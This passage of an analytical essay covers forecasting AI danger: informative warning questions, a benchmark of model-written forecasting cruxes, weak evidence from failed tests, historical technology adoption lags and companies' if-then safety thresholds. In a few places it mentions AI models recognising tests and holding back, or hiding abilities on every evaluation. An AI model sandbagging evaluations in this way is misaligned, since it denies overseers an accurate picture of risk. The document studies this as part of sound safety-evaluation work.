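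The interviewers and several colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each question on a shorter list. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. The comparison somewhat favors the interview questions, because most of the 13 had already passed a screening by the same superforecasters, while the website questions were picked mainly for popularity.

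The averages can also depend heavily on one forecaster. The top question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money, among other things. It scored 3.6% of the maximum, mostly because of one superforecaster, who gave it a 0.5% chance and would have raised a forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The highest score overall, 6.3%, was for a scenario in which AI kills more than a million people and the world fails to respond effectively. That would be strong evidence of worse to come, but it would be a poor warning because the harm would already be enormous. A search for informative questions will tend to favor events like this unless it also requires that they happen early enough for people to act on them.

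### CruxBench

These studies measured how far people expected to change their minds, and people might predict that wrongly. Dai and colleagues instead measured how far prices moved on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Prices there can be read as probabilities, because a contract that pays $1 if an event happens will trade at about 30 cents when traders think the chance is 30%. The researchers selected 293 of more than 108,000 markets, choosing ones with a yes-or-no answer, enough trading and real uncertainty, and leaving out sports, cryptocurrency and weather.

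For each market, they chose a period of up to 30 days and gave eight language models the same news articles from before it began. Each model, without web search, proposed one crux that should be settled within the period. Another model judged whether and when each event had happened, and it agreed with human checkers on 92.6% of a sample.

Nobody can observe what the price would have been if the crux had gone the other way, so the value of a single question can't be calculated from prices. Dai and colleagues instead gave each crux a score of

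p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)],

where p is the average price in the 24 hours before the answer and p′ the average in the 24 hours after. The score is zero if the price doesn't move. Averaged over many questions, it estimates the value of information, provided that prices don't drift predictably up or down. Averaging the observed falls in entropy would estimate the same thing but gives odd results in single cases. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%, uncertainty has grown, so the fall in entropy is −0.53 bits, while this formula gives 0.74.

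| Source of the question | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| Random moment in the period | 0.007 |
| Best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three models beat the random moment by a statistically significant margin. The best score was about twice the random one but only an eighth of the score possible with hindsight, which is an unfair target because some of the biggest price moves were noise or complete surprises. More capable models wrote better questions, with a correlation of 0.90 between the score and a general index of ability. Giving three other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions also reduced their average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176.

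The wording of the questions greatly affected their scores. One market was on whether NewJeans, a South Korean pop group in a contract dispute, would perform again in 2025. Four models wrote questions about talks, statements or renewed activity, and each scored 0.502 bits when the group announced its return on November 12. Three others wrote questions about events such as a live performance or concert dates, which did not come in time, and scored 0.0007 bits. A strict milestone is easier to judge, but important news may arrive before the milestone is met.

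CruxBench had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people choose questions better or worse than the models do. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures can't provide that comparison, because they come from stated beliefs rather than prices. The eight models in CruxBench are also older than today's leading ones.

This evidence bears only indirectly on AI danger. The markets in CruxBench resolved within months and traders reacted to news within hours, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable feedback. If picking informative events is hard under those conditions, it is probably harder for AI danger, although experts who have mapped the steps to one particular harm would know much more than a model with ten news articles.

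### When a test finds nothing

In CruxBench, 64.2% of the cruxes resolved to "No" because the event had not happened by the deadline, and prices often barely moved. Failed tests of AI systems are usually weak evidence too, for additional reasons.

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that some current AI system has a dangerous ability. Their test catches 90% of systems that have it and wrongly flags 2% of those that don't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.02, or 45, and raises the forecast to 98%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.10/0.98, or about 0.1, and lowers it to 9%.

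Testers may not get the best out of a system, a problem researchers call poor elicitation. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79% by adding the words "Let's think step by step". Anyone who had tested the model without those words would have badly underestimated it. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and hold back or act more cautiously than usual. And the most capable system may not be available to test. Outsiders who tested only public models in November 2026 would have missed the internal Claude models behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

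Suppose there is an 80% chance that the testers elicit the ability properly, a 90% chance that a capable system performs at its full ability, and a 75% chance that the capable system is among those they can test. The test now detects the ability in only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 49%, of the cases where it exists. A success still raises the forecast from 50% to 96%, but a failure lowers it only to 34%, because the testers would often see a failure even if the ability existed.

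Successes can mislead too, for example if the answers were in the system's training data or a person gave it crucial help. If 20% of incapable systems passed the same test, a success would raise the forecast to only 71%. But investigators can check a success for these faults, and they have little to examine after a failure.

This makes the best crux from the adversarial collaboration less reassuring than it looks. The crux was expected to reduce disagreement mainly if evaluators found nothing by the end of 2030. How much the concerned group should then relax would depend on how hard the evaluators had tried and whether they had tested the companies' best internal systems.

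### Counting the same evidence twice

When several demonstrations arrive together, it is tempting to multiply their likelihood ratios. That is correct only if, once we know whether the danger is near, one result tells us nothing more about the others. Otherwise the ratio for the second signal has to take the first into account:

P(S₂ | U and S₁) / P(S₂ | not U and S₁).

Suppose two benchmark results each have Signal A's ratio of 3.9. Multiplying the ratios would raise a forecast from 10% to 62%. But if both scores rise whenever models improve in general, the second result may add little evidence once the first is known. Suppose that, given the first result, the second had a 95% chance of occurring if the danger was near and an 80% chance if it wasn't. Its ratio would then be only 1.19, and the forecast would rise from 10% to 30% after the first result and to 34% after the second.

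Traders in one CruxBench market seem to have avoided this mistake. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders gave about a 24% chance that any would be returned by the end of the year. When French authorities announced two arrests, the price rose to about 43%, a shift of 0.135 bits. Formal charges four days later shifted it by 0.002 bits, because traders already expected them.

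McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about combinations of four warning signs: the AI restrictions on people's lives, the million deaths, the shutdown of an AI system that had sought power, and experts' agreement that extinction-level pathogens would soon be practical to make. Rated one at a time, the signs multiplied the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk by 13.4, 23.2, 2.4 and 1.9 on average. Together, they multiplied them by 10.7. The joint figure is lower than two of the single ones partly because it comes from a later survey that averaged answers differently, and because one person's answers had pushed up some of the single figures. Even so, the single figures can't simply be multiplied together, because their product, about 1,400, would turn the group's original average forecast of 0.25% into a probability of about 350%.

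## Estimating the time from first demonstration to use

A signal that raises the forecast of danger doesn't show how long people have to respond. One way to estimate the lag from a first demonstration to practical use is to look at how long earlier technologies took. Researchers have collected figures for dozens of them, mostly in decades, but these are hard to apply to AI, partly because the researchers timed different things.

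### Where the clock starts and stops

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) gives 69 years for the spread of the car in the United States, from 1885, when the first vehicle with a combustion engine appeared, to 1954, when American households had a fifth as many vehicles as they would have in 2014. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) gives 23 years, from 1888, when manufacturers first sold cars in series, to 1911, when cars had reached about 2.5% of their potential market. The interval is 82 years with the earliest start considered in the second paper, a steam vehicle of 1873, and the latest end.

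Five technologies appear in both studies:

| Technology | Gross and colleagues (years) | Bento and Wilson, main estimate | Bento and Wilson, longest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 69 | 23 | 82 |
| Wind power | 40 | 15 | 115 |
| Nuclear power | 39 | 13 | 22 |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs | 33 | 20 | 27 |
| Mobile phones | 29 | 14 | 55 |

For nuclear power and light bulbs, Gross and colleagues report a longer time than even the longest estimate, because they used a later endpoint and looked at different countries.

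The starting point matters just as much. Gross and colleagues count 55 years for solar panels, from a Bell Laboratories cell in 1954 to widespread use in Germany in 2009. But physicists had observed the underlying effect in the 1870s, and starting there would add about 80 years. Similarly, an AI company may see its system do something months before the public does. Measuring from the public demonstration would then understate the lag.

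Both studies were about how quickly clean energy could spread, so it made sense to measure the time until a technology reached a given market share. For a dangerous capability, the measured period should end when someone who would cause harm can first use it successfully. No dataset measures that directly, so the historical figures have to be broken into parts before they are very useful.

### Energy, consumer products and cancer drugs

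Gross and colleagues timed 13 innovations, including cash machines, video recorders and nuclear power. The median time from invention, usually the first laboratory test of a prototype, to 20% of peak use was 32 years. The LCD television was the fastest at 20 years and the car was the slowest. The median time before a product reached the market was 18 years, with a range of 5 to 37, and the median time from then to widespread use was also 18. (The medians of two stages don't have to add up to the median of the whole.)

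Products that replaced something similar took a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for products that needed a new market. The cathode-ray television took 44 years, and the LCD television took less than half as long. When LCD sets arrived, people already had broadcasts to watch and a place in the living room for a television.

Bento and Wilson found a similar difference among 16 energy technologies. The "formative phase", from the first serial sales to adoption by 2.5% of the potential market, averaged 17 years for technologies that could readily replace an existing one and 31 years for those that couldn't. They sorted the technologies by their own judgement and used a lenient statistical test, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. But the pattern is plausible and probably applies to AI. A criminal who already breaks into computers can switch to a better program, while someone who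 has never worked in a laboratory has to acquire a laboratory before they can use an AI system's advice.

Across all 16 technologies, the formative phase averaged 22 years and ranged from 4 to 85. Without the stationary steam engine, which took 85 years, the average falls to about 18. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend toward shorter phases in recent times. Newer products seemed to spread faster in the study by Gross and colleagues, but this may partly reflect their method, which records when a product passes 20% of its peak to date. A product that is still spreading passes that mark before it reaches 20% of its eventual peak, so its lag looks too short. The two studies therefore give little support for shortening every old lag on the assumption that everything moves faster now.

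Some of the lag in these datasets is not due to technical difficulty. Engineers invented the combined-cycle gas turbine, an efficient type of power plant, in 1949, but Britain had none in commercial use until 1990. European rules had restricted the use of gas for generating electricity for the previous 15 years. Once the rules changed, the plants took only five years to reach widespread use. A forecaster who saw only the 46-year total would badly overestimate how long adoption takes once such a barrier is removed.

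Safety trials seem to account for only a small part of the time it takes to develop a new drug. In *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer*, McNamee and Ledley (2017) tracked the research behind 138 cancer drugs by counting publications, which typically grow slowly at first, then very fast, then slowly again. They treated the start of the fast growth as the beginning of a technology and the end of it as the point when the technology was established. For cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006, an average of 41 years passed from the beginning of the technology to approval. Clinical trials and regulatory review took only about seven of those years, so most of the wait would have remained even without any safety rules.

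The time to approval varied with the kind of drug. Biological drugs, and drugs that chemists designed to act on a known target, were approved an average of 44 years after the technology began and about 14 years after it was established. Drugs that researchers found by testing many substances took an average of 34 years, and most were approved before the technology was established. Publication counts are a crude measure of maturity, and McNamee and Ledley don't claim that maturity causes approval. Still, it makes sense that people who can find a solution by trial and error don't have to wait for the theory. AI systems are good at trial and error when they can check the results, so an estimate that assumes someone must understand a problem before solving it may be too long.

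### Why AI could be faster or slower

Half the typical lag in Gross and colleagues' data came after the product was on sale, while it spread to a mass market. A dangerous capability could skip that stage, because one capable user may be enough to cause harm. Software is also easy to copy. A new AI model can reach every existing user on the day of its release, whereas power plants last for decades and their owners seldom replace them early. Cyberattacks require no physical construction, and some recent milestones in that field have been months apart.

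Urgency shortens lags too. Bento and Wilson's three shortest formative phases outside coal power all had links to the Second World War: four years for catalytic cracking, a way of refining oil into fuels such as gasoline, seven for jet aircraft and 13 for nuclear power. (They timed catalytic cracking differently because they lacked data.) The military wanted the products badly, cared little about price and made companies share their inventions. The first atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and the project to build it cost about $30 billion in today's money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made $51.4 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 alone, mostly in computing infrastructure for AI, according to Joshua Hong's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). AI developers therefore have budgets on a wartime scale, though they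 share much less with one another than wartime contractors did.

Other differences make the lag longer. Software can't produce a physical weapon by itself, so someone still has to get the equipment and make it work. The wartime bomb project was secret, but it could requisition factories. Secrecy slows down small groups because they can't advertise for staff, ask outside experts for help or buy unusual materials without attracting attention.

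Like Project Hindsight and TRACES, these studies started from successes, so they understate the typical lag. Suppose ten technologies were first demonstrated 40 years ago. Five came into wide use, after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years, and the other five still haven't. A study of the successes would report a median lag of 20 years. The median for all ten is at least 30 years, and could be infinite if the other five never come into wide use. An estimate for a new demonstration therefore needs to include some probability that the technology will never be widely used.

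### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how long the lag can be even for AI. In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could finish a course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours.

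The distance a car could cover before failing had grown about 18-fold in 19 months. American drivers at the time covered roughly 70 million miles for each road death. At that rate of improvement, cars would have been able to go that far without failing in about seven years, by late 2012. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the company's self-driving cars within five years. The project became a separate company, Waymo, which opened a paid service with nobody in the driver's seat to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, 15 years after the race.

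Most of that time went into reliability. The desert had no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic, so finishing the course showed little about how a car would handle them. Rare failures also take a long time to rule out. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To be that confident that a car kills fewer people per mile than human drivers did in 2005, its developer would need about 210 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take nearly ten years to cover that distance. Developers also use simulations and count minor crashes, which are more common and so give an answer sooner.

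By late October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, according to Joshua Hong. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and had reached 400,000 a week by February 2026. Anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail a car since October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

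The service still has problems that the first demonstration couldn't have revealed. Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter had no rider, and that remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides. Waymo had also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the quarter on revenue of $372 million. The cars also take time to build. Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It has to borrow money to buy the extra 16,000 cars, though copying its software to them costs almost nothing.

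Driverless cars are still young by the standards of the historical studies. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, or about one in every 2,400 of the roughly 80 billion miles Californians drive in a quarter. If the potential market is all driving in the state, Waymo would have to grow 60-fold to reach the 2.5% share at which Bento and Wilson stop measuring. That would take about six years if its mileage doubled every year, and ten if it grew 50% a year. If the market is only taxi rides, Waymo's share is already much larger.

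Someone who wants to cause harm would need far less reliability than taxi passengers expect, so 15 years is probably too long an estimate for most dangers. But users who accept more risk have also had to wait. In 2000 Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA held its races partly to help meet that goal, but the armed forces fell far short of it.

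### Poor first versions and sudden jumps

The gap between finishing a desert course and carrying a passenger is typical of new technology. Korzekwa (2022) argues in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a major invention almost always has very little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to carry a few hundred characters and failed after three weeks. The first nonstop flight across the ocean took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. Inventors racing to be first put all their effort into the one quality they need, such as range, and sacrifice the rest.

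Technologies often improve quickly after the first demonstration. Korzekwa reports that the brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. The early improvements are often easy ones that the inventors didn't stop to make. Most important technologies looked slow, expensive and unreliable at first, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a demonstration for those flaws.

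The clearest exception is the nuclear weapon, which worked as a weapon from the start. Its designers were short of time and material, so they solved many of the practical problems before the first test. Korzekwa thinks a state spending billions of dollars could produce an AI system whose first version was already a major risk. A company could also keep improving a model in private, so that outsiders first saw the capability in a finished product.

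Korzekwa acknowledges that the patterns are impressions from several years of research rather than the result of a statistical test, that the sample is biased, and that the explanations are mostly speculative. Korzekwa estimates a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. Computer chips are a well-known exception to the pattern of fast improvement, since they improved at a very steady rate even when the underlying technology changed.

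Much of this comes from a larger study by Korzekwa's research group, AI Impacts (2015), which the group updated until 2021. The group looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technological progress and measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level. In 1956, for example, a British jet raised the airspeed record from 822 to 1,132 miles an hour. The record had been rising by about 16 miles an hour a year, so the jump equaled about 19 years of progress.

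Ten events clearly produced jumps equal to more than a century of progress. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, the first nonstop transatlantic flight and a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones. Another 53 events produced jumps that were smaller or less certain. Twelve of the 38 measures had at least one large, clear jump. But AI Impacts chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps, and calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how common they are in similar trends. It also expects that many minor errors remain in the data. Neither of the two AI measures, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years, but two measures are far too few to support a conclusion.

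A large jump in one measure doesn't always make a technology useful. The failed telegraph cable of 1858 is one of the ten jumps because it put the speed of short messages more than 2,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. But a ship was still faster for a long letter, and a cable that lasted didn't come for another eight years.

Steady progress can also produce a sudden jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft flew about as fast as the best ocean liners sailed, but its range was far too short to cross the Atlantic. Aircraft gained speed and range for the next 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. Then in 1919 a bomber finally had enough range, and it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Range had been the limiting factor, and anyone who tracked it could have seen the jump coming. A dangerous capability could appear just as suddenly if an AI system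 had been improving at every step except one.

### Splitting the lag into parts

A forecaster can make better use of this history by dividing the lag into parts and estimating each one. Four parts cover most cases:

- Reliability: the time until the system succeeds often enough for the user's purpose.
- Cost: the time until the user can afford it.
- Replication: the time until someone other than the first developer can do the same thing.
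- Adoption: the time the user then needs to get the system, learn to use it and assemble anything physical that the task requires.

For cost and reliability, the calculation is

years = log(improvement needed) / log(improvement per year).

If the cost must fall a hundredfold and falls tenfold a year, that part takes log 100 / log 10, or two years. If the cost falls threefold a year, it takes 4.2 years. The result depends heavily on the rate, and the desert races show that an early rate can be very misleading, so it is safer to calculate the time with both a fast rate and a slow one.

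Suppose an AI system completes a dangerous task for the first time. It succeeds in half of its attempts, and each attempt costs $100,000. The forecaster is worried about a small group that can spend $1,000 per attempt and needs a failure rate of at most 5%. The failure rate must therefore fall tenfold, which takes 3.3 halvings. The rates and the last two rows of the table are invented for the example.

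| Part | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1.1 years (failures halve every four months) | 3.3 years (failures halve every year) |
| Cost | 2 years (falls tenfold a year) | 4.2 years (falls threefold a year) |
| Replication | 0.5 years | 2 years |
| Adoption | 0.25 years | 1.5 years |

Adding up each column gives a range of 3.9 to 11 years, but that is probably too long, because developers can make a system cheaper and more reliable at the same time, while others work on copying it. If only adoption has to wait for the rest, the lag is the longest of the first three parts plus adoption, or about 2.3 to 5.7 years. Replication makes no difference here, because even in the slow case it takes no longer than the fastest fall in cost. Publishing the model would therefore help the group only if it also made the system cheaper to run.

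The estimate also depends on the user. A government agency could pay $100,000 an attempt today, so it wouldn't have to wait for the cost to fall, and its range would be about 1.4 to 4.8 years. A taxi company has to wait for reliability because it can't undo a crash, but the agency might not have to if its failures are harmless and easy to spot, because it can try again. Seven independent attempts at 50% each give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. That would leave only replication and adoption, which take between nine months and three and a half years.

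For the small group, suppose that reliability, cost and adoption are each equally likely to be fast or slow, independently of one another. The lag would then be under three years only if all three are fast, which has a one in eight chance. But general progress in AI could speed up all three. If they are always fast together or slow together, the chance of a lag under three years rises to one in two. A forecaster who doesn't know how closely they are linked should therefore report a range of roughly two to six years, and a chance of between one in eight and one in two that a three-year response would come too late. The forecast should also include some further probability that the group never succeeds.

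## Setting the threshold and the response in advance

A forecast that a small group is two to six years from using a dangerous capability is of little use until someone decides how to respond. If the people responsible wait for the demonstration before discussing the response, they lose lead time, and those who would have to pay for the response have a reason to find the demonstration unconvincing. Several AI companies have tried to avoid this by publishing rules for responding to capabilities their models don't yet have.

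### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and if they aren't ready, the developer delays release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A company could offer such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The company would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A company that couldn't do both would not release the model or even keep it.

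People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree in advance on the threshold and the response. Someone who thinks it is imminent expects protections soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects to pay for little more than tests. Agreeing beforehand matters because, as Yudkowsky argued, an ambiguous signal seldom creates agreement by itself.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that could trigger such rules:

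- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a state program with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
- making professional persuasion dramatically more effective for each dollar spent
- dramatically improving the cyber operations of a state program with moderate resources
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
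- automating AI research and development, or dramatically speeding it up.

To make the list, a capability had to create a plausible route to enormous damage, roughly a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. It also had to be something that might emerge fairly soon, could be tested for, and would take difficult preparation to guard against. These conditions exclude fraud, for example. AI could make fraud much easier, but early incidents might lead banks to improve their detection before the losses became very large. Karnofsky calls the list a sketch and doesn't offer detailed evidence for any of the six capabilities.

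### The dangerous level and the test that warns of it

Nobody can test directly whether a model has reached the dangerous level for weapons advice, because the ideal experiment would have untrained people try to make and release a weapon. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause real damage, but there would be no practical way to find out, so Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it could.

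Limit evals are slow and expensive, so companies mostly use easier tests, such as written questions. An easier test is useful if a model that fails it would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A failure is then reassuring, and a pass removes that reassurance without showing that the model would pass the limit eval. For example, o3's virology score removed one reason to think the model knew too little to help.

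The primer also suggests having a human expert play the part of a future AI system and advise novices by chat. The transcripts would show which questions the novices most needed help with, and testers could turn those into a cheap automated test. The experiment would also help identify the binding constraint by showing which steps novices still failed with an expert's advice.

### How early the warning must come

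A commitment can leave a buffer by triggering protections when tests suggest that the dangerous level is near. The size of the buffer depends on how fast the models are improving. Suppose a measure of the capability doubles every d months, tests run every T months and the response takes R months. A model might pass the warning level just after a test, so the developer could lose T months before noticing and then need another R months to respond. The warning level should therefore be

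dangerous level / 2^((T + R)/d).

| Doubling time (months) | Time between tests (months) | Response time (months) | Warning level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | about 1/40 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | about 1/10 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | about 1/6 |

If the danger begins when a system can complete projects that take a skilled person 160 hours, the warning in the first case should come at 10 hours. If the doubling time is three months instead of four, it should come at 4 hours. The warning level should be even lower to allow for any time spent arguing about the result.

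Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company once had a fixed margin of this kind. Under its original 2023 policy, tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from the threshold. The current policy's example of normal progress is a year in which more computing power and better algorithms together amount to a ninefold scale-up. At that rate, a sixfold margin would last about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, with an 81-fold scale-up in a year, the margin would last about five months.

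Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing was mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin.

The arithmetic assumes steady growth, which can fail in several ways. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Sixteen months would then contain nearly five doublings instead of four, and the warning would have to come at about 1/29 of the dangerous level. A better way of using an existing model can also raise its performance suddenly. Kojima's five added words raised performance by more than two doublings without any new training. A percentage score can't keep doubling, so a test on which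 models already get 60% needs a different measure.

The most serious failure occurs when a missing ingredient holds back a capability. Early aircraft, for example, lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, so extrapolating the record for the crossing would have given no warning of the first flights across, however large the margin.

### When acting is worth the cost

The margin determines when a warning should come, but someone still has to decide how strong the evidence must be before acting on it. The simplest rule is to act when

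P > C / (loss × share averted),

where P is the probability of the harm and C is the cost of acting. With a cost of 1, a loss of 100 and half the loss averted, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. At exactly 2%, someone who acts on 50 such warnings pays 50 and averts one loss of 50. The rule therefore tolerates 49 false alarms for each real danger.

This affects the choice between Signal A, the weaker but more common signal from the earlier calculation, and Signal B, the stronger but rarer one. The table shows the net benefit for each over the same 1,000 situations, assuming the response averts half of a loss of 100.

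| Cost of the response | Always act | Act only on Signal A | Act only on Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 440 |
| 10 | −5,000 | 1,000 | 350 |
| 20 | −15,000 | −1,000 | 250 |

The lowest-cost response should start without waiting for a signal, because the starting forecast of 10% is far above its 2% threshold. Karnofsky leaves low-cost protections out of if-then commitments for the same reason, since developers can adopt them as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible. If the response has a cost of 10, Signal A is the better trigger, even though 70% of its alarms are false. Waiting for Signal B, which misses 91 of the 100 dangers, is worthwhile only at a cost of 20. It therefore makes sense to attach different responses to different levels of evidence, for instance more testing first, then restrictions on users, then a pause.

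The inputs are much less certain than they look here. If the loss could be anywhere from 20 to 500, the threshold for a response that costs 1 ranges from 10% to 0.4%. The rule also leaves out the chance that, after repeated false alarms, people will ignore the next one.

If one company pauses and its competitors carry on, the pause may avert only 2% of the loss instead of half. The threshold for the same pause then rises from 2% to 50%. A government that could stop all the companies at once should therefore be willing to act on much weaker evidence than a single company would.

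### How tests can miss the crossing

A threshold is no use if tests don't notice when a model passes it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place danger on a single scale and assume that every test above a system's true level fails, so there are no false alarms. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the chance of missing that a system at level y has passed threshold y* is

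exp[−k(y − y*)].

If the rate varies, the exponent adds up the rates over the whole range between the threshold and the system's level.

In the main examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and systems gain one unit per time step. The figures match a rate of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones. In two cases, the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had funded harder tests.

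| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | almost zero | 0.5 |
| Weak throughout | just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | about 10% | just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | about 40% | 1.27 |

Weak tests are surprisingly good at detecting that a threshold has been crossed if they continue beyond it, because each harder test is another chance to notice. If the threshold is set where the tests are already very weak, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%, however good the tests are at lower levels. But putting all the effort into the hardest tests leaves people unaware of how close the danger is. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current level and more severe ones.

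The numbers are only illustrative. The formula also assumes that misses at different levels are independent, which is doubtful if the same fault spoils every test. If there is a 20% chance that a model hides its ability on every test, the chance of a miss with weak tests rises from 8% to 27%, and even perfect tests of the usual kind can't bring it below 20%.

Testers can also detect that a system has crossed a threshold and explain the result away. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing, especially when a warning arrives just before a deadline. Competition makes this worse because it gives companies a reason to spend on capabilities rather than on tests for more severe dangers.

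### What the companies' thresholds require

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it could open unprecedented ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds:

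- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts that a team would need to develop new ones
- having enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams, with tests for now focused on AI research.

For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, along with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

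Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the 2024 version of its framework, which the Carnegie Endowment primer describes, the company planned to choose protections for each level case by case. If a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other measures such as more precise early-warning tests.

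Thresholds for uplift also need a fixed baseline. If testers compare each new model with the best tools available at the time, every model may look like a small step even as the total help grows. OpenAI's High level for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique by AI Lab Watch. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for new weapons.

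Both companies have changed their rules several times:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops the sixfold margin and extends the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic makes the ability to copy itself and survive independently a reason for more tests, not for stronger protections | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs | Tighter |
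| April 2025 | OpenAI moves persuasion out of its framework | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI starts studying whether models hide abilities or undermine safeguards | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to pause on its own if its protections aren't ready | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic adds regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic clarifies what counts as dramatic acceleration of AI research | Redefined |

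Some of these changes are smaller than they look. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after previously refusing to release anything above "medium". But the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe the model's ability before safeguards are applied. The larger concession was that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

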